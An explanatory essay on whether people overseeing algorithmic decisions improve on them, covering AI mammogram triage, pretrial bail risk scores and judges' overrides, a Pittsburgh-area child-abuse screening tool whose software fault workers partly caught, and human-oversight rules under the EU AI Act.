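Failures this rare are hard to detect. Suppose a screening programme lets an AI clear 150,000 mammograms and has radiologists recheck a random 1% of them. At 23 cancers per 100,000, those 1,500 mammograms would most likely contain none. A fault in the AI could then go unnoticed until interval cancers appeared.

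A cautious threshold would limit the number of additional cancers missed. In the Norwegian data, the AI gave its lowest score to 22% of mammograms, including 26 of the 1,254 cancers. But radiologists had also missed 23 of those 26 at screening. If the AI had cleared only that group, the programme would have missed three of the 949 cancers that its radiologists found.

People might also lose practice if the AI took all the easy cases. If PRAIM's radiologists had not read the mammograms tagged normal, cancer would have been more than twice as common among those they did read. Readers who expect more cancer may call back more women, and trainees may need to see many healthy breasts to learn what is normal. None of these studies measured these effects. Budzyń and colleagues reported a drop in detection in Poland, which is a reason for concern, but the doctors there had been sharing examinations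 with an AI. Under deferral, people would still practise working unaided, though mainly on difficult cases.

A hospital could also send people a random share of the easy cases. This would give them practice and provide new records of their unaided judgment, which the hospital needs to keep the deferral rule accurate. If radiologists had read one in ten of the mammograms tagged normal in PRAIM, the saving in reading work would have fallen only from 57% to 51%.

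## What happens when judges and caseworkers can overrule a risk score?

Judges and caseworkers often overrule risk scores, and the results vary from place to place. In one US city, nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. In a Wisconsin county, judges made about as many mistakes with a score as without one, and following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail. The most encouraging evidence comes from a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff often overruled scores that a software fault had made wrong.

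### What the scores take in and put out

Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the person must put up money to go home before trial. Dozens of jurisdictions give the judge a score called the Public Safety Assessment. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), it is based on the person's age and eight details of their charges and criminal record. It rates the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violent crime. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release without bail.

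The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in the county around Pittsburgh, draws on far more data. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The tool searches public records on everyone connected with the report, including welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). It estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely someone is to report the family again. The worker sees only the highest score, from 1 to 20, that any child received on either measure.

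Pretrial scores are typical of algorithms with middling accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six such scores that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. So if one defendant goes on to offend or miss court and another doesn't, the score ranks the first as riskier about two times in three. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a study in which COMPAS, a commercial score, was 65% accurate at predicting new crimes within two years, while people recruited online, most with no legal training, were 62% accurate. But they were told the right answer after each prediction, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in studies without such feedback.

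Most risk scores are simple statistical formulas, but more advanced software might not help much. Machine learning gains most from rich data such as images, sound or text, while a defendant's file usually consists of a few facts about age, charges and criminal record. Reoffending is also hard to measure, because arrest records miss unreported crimes and depend on where the police look.

### What would a jailed defendant have done?

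Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and jails 30. Of the 70, 14 (20%) miss a court date. If 24 of the jailed defendants would also have missed court, the judge was good at identifying risky defendants. If only six would have, the judge could have done as well by choosing at random. Nobody can tell which is true, because none of the 30 had the chance to miss court. A risk score that would have released 20 of them is equally hard to evaluate.

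Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. They can't solve it just by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record. Two men may have identical records, but the judge jails one because he threatened a witness, a threat that isn't in the data. If researchers assume that he would have behaved as well as the other man, an algorithm that would have released him looks better than it is.

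A second difficulty is that a judge may not be trying to predict the same thing as the algorithm. Judges also consider what punishment a crime deserves when they pass sentence, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may instead reflect what the judge thought the crime deserved.

### An algorithm against New York's bail judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to get round both problems by studying bail decisions in New York City. They chose bail because the law there limits judges mainly to considering the defendant's risk, which leaves less room for other aims. To deal with the missing outcomes, they used the fact that the court assigned cases more or less at random to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others.

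For example, suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, strict judges release 80, and both see similar defendants. Researchers can have the algorithm choose which 10 of the lenient judges' 90 to jail, picking those it rates riskiest, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judges' 80. They know the outcomes for everyone in the comparison because all of them were released.

That method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate the outcomes for those people, and they tested how much the results changed if those people were riskier than their records suggested.

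In the simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release risky people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. When stricter judges jailed more people, they drew them from across the whole range of risk instead of choosing the next riskiest. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. That fits Dawes's view that experts know what to look for but combine that information inconsistently.

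These figures compare an algorithm with judges who never saw its predictions, so they can't show whether judges would have used the predictions well. Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting risk. Using an algorithm only for the decisions where judges made systematic errors gave a clear improvement. Whether it was better to replace all the judges' decisions depended on how one weighs jailing people against the harm they might do if released.

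### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose which cases would include the Public Safety Assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published in 2025, analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment. The table uses counts from the 2024 preprint.

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
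|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the score | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Chose signature bond, score recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Chose bail, score recommended signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Chose bail in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the score made judges agree with it slightly more often but hardly changed how often they imposed bail. The score recommended bail in over a third of cases, which was more often than the judges imposed it.

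The random assignment lets researchers compare mistakes made with and without the score, even though they never learn what people given bail would have done without it. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people. Because the assignment was random, about the same number in each half would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If judges without the score release 570 of those people without bail and judges with the score release 560, then judges with the score must have imposed unnecessary bail on about 10 more people.

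In the actual data, the score made no significant difference to how often judges made mistakes. A decision counted as a mistake if a person released on a signature bond was arrested for a new crime, or if a person given bail would not have been arrested for one had they been released on a signature bond.

The score alone is harder to assess, because outcomes are missing wherever the judge imposed bail but following the score would have meant release. The researchers could only calculate best and worst cases for its performance. Even so, they found that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judges' decisions did. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also too harsh when given the same facts.

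The paper describes the score alone as less accurate than the judges, but for new crimes this depends on how different mistakes are weighted. The judges were clearly better overall only if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the data don't show which was better. The score alone was not clearly better under any weighting.

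The researchers also looked for cases in which judges should see the score. Their best rule showed the score only for people with high ratings and a violence flag, and reduced the share of wrong decisions by just one percentage point.

This analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which reached a similar conclusion. People committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the score and 27% of cases without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The score also made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

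The score did change some decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative reasons why this made no difference to outcomes. One is that the score predicted badly in Dane County, where people with high ratings missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself had little effect on behavior. They estimate that the bail decision would change how only about 5% of the people arrested behaved. If so, even perfect predictions couldn't have prevented much crime through bail, though they could have spared many people bail that served no purpose.

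Judges in Utah, by contrast, were much harsher than the same score. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases from another randomised trial there. When judges did not see the score, they imposed cash bail on someone it would have recommended releasing in 52.7% of cases, compared with 46.1% when they saw it. The more harmful one thinks cash bail is, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

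Utah's judges made these decisions from paper files, without a hearing, so they could not see or question the defendant. Any information that the score lacked came mainly from the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, and any online search the judge chose to run.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

Averages like those from Dane County can hide large differences between judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, measures these differences in a US city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a judge who jailed more people would appear better at predicting who would cause trouble.

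When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Angelova and colleagues then gathered details that the algorithm didn't use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or lived out of state, and what the pretrial officer recommended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these details improved a model's predictions of the better judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

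So both groups had private information, but only the better judges seem to have known which of it mattered. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study covered 62 judges and the best 10% were about six people. A court that wanted to reserve overrides for its best judges would also need a long record of each judge's decisions and their outcomes to identify them.

This result looks hard to reconcile with Dane County, where the judges did at least as well as the score. The results may differ partly because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm or the judge was better at ranking people by risk. The Wisconsin analysis tested the score's recommendations, including how readily the local formula recommended bail. A score that ranks people well can still do badly if the threshold for bail is too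 low. In Dane County, though, the ranking seems to have been weak as well.

### Other reasons to follow a score or ignore it

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks a recommendation changes the consequences a judge could face for a decision. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm advised release.

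Elections seem to have a similar effect in the opposite direction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova and colleagues (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial barely changed, so following the algorithm more often under public pressure did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

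In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score to help judges choose alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges departed from its advice in consistent ways, which suggests they had aims besides preventing crime.

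According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those departures were related to a defendant's age, marriage, job and race. The first three were associated with lighter sentences than the score advised, while Black defendants received longer ones. A judge may reasonably think that a young offender deserves mercy even if young people reoffend more, and in that case the override isn't a mistake. The longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to defend. Studies that report only how often judges follow a score don't distinguish between these two kinds of override.

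In a simulation, strictly following the score led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. The score also influenced judges less over time, which suggests they were not growing dependent on it.

### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

The county around Pittsburgh introduced its screening tool in August 2016. If a child's risk score for removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool labeled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using 11,802 reports in which the worker had a real choice.

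Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, probably because the number of investigators hadn't changed. But the mix of reports they chose did change, and the share they investigated among reports that belonged in the mandatory group rose from 58% to 71%.

The county later discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, which made the tool ignore parts of a family's history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers could therefore study whether workers noticed errors in real cases, which would have been unethical to introduce on purpose.

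Workers noticed many of the wrong scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated about 60% of the reports whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Of the reports that were investigated, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were about as likely to investigate families that belonged in the mandatory group when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right.

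The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Across most of the range, they treated reports with inflated scores much like correctly scored ones. At the top of the range, they investigated 66% of all reports shown as mandatory and 57% of those wrongly shown as mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could open the records the tool was misreading. The tool also showed only a number, without listing the facts behind it. A list might have revealed the zeros, but workers might also have trusted it and stopped checking the records.

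This is good evidence that people can protect a system against a software fault, but it doesn't show that they improve on a score that works properly. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have shown, but the correct score could also be a poor prediction. Some records had also changed by the time the researchers recalculated the scores, although the researchers think this mattered less than the fault. The selective labels problem affects child protection too, because nobody visits a family whose report the worker closes.

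### Did the workers' discretion change racial disparities?

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial gaps. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed workers. If the tool had decided alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the workers' actual decisions.

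The workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for information the tool didn't have. Some workers gave less weight to scores that were high because of old or irrelevant records. The effect on accuracy was less clear, so the study doesn't prove that the workers made better decisions. The comparison is also hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide by itself.

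Discretion doesn't always narrow racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's earlier study of Kentucky bail decisions, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. An agency therefore has to record which advice its staff override, and for whom, to know whether their discretion makes decisions fairer.

### Laws that require a person to decide

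The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many of those used in policing and the courts. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Under a separate article, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

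When the EU passed the Act in 2024, it set Article 14 to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, compares 41 policies that call for human oversight with the research on how people use algorithms. Green concludes that the policies wrongly assume people can provide the oversight they require, when people mostly can't. They follow bad advice, override good advice and sometimes add biases of their own.

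Green's second objection is that the rules do harm even when everyone obeys them. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of whoever chose the algorithm. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works in practice, and to get approval from the public or its representatives.

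The results from the courts mostly support Green's first point. A law like Article 14 can guarantee judges the power to override a score, but the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study already had that power, and 90% of them used it badly. Telling people to stay aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since warnings have had mixed results in experiments.

The best argument for letting people overrule a score is that they can catch rare, serious errors, even if they don't improve the average decision. Hotline workers in Pennsylvania caught such errors for many families whose risk the tool had understated. Without them, visits to those children would have depended on the faulty scores. In Dane County, removing the judge would have led to more unnecessary bail.

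That reply doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence, and he isn't arguing that algorithms should decide alone. But the reply does suggest what an agency should have to prove. The hotline workers had access to the original records, time to read them and the authority to disagree, all of which a law can require. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether workers who started later would catch the same errors.
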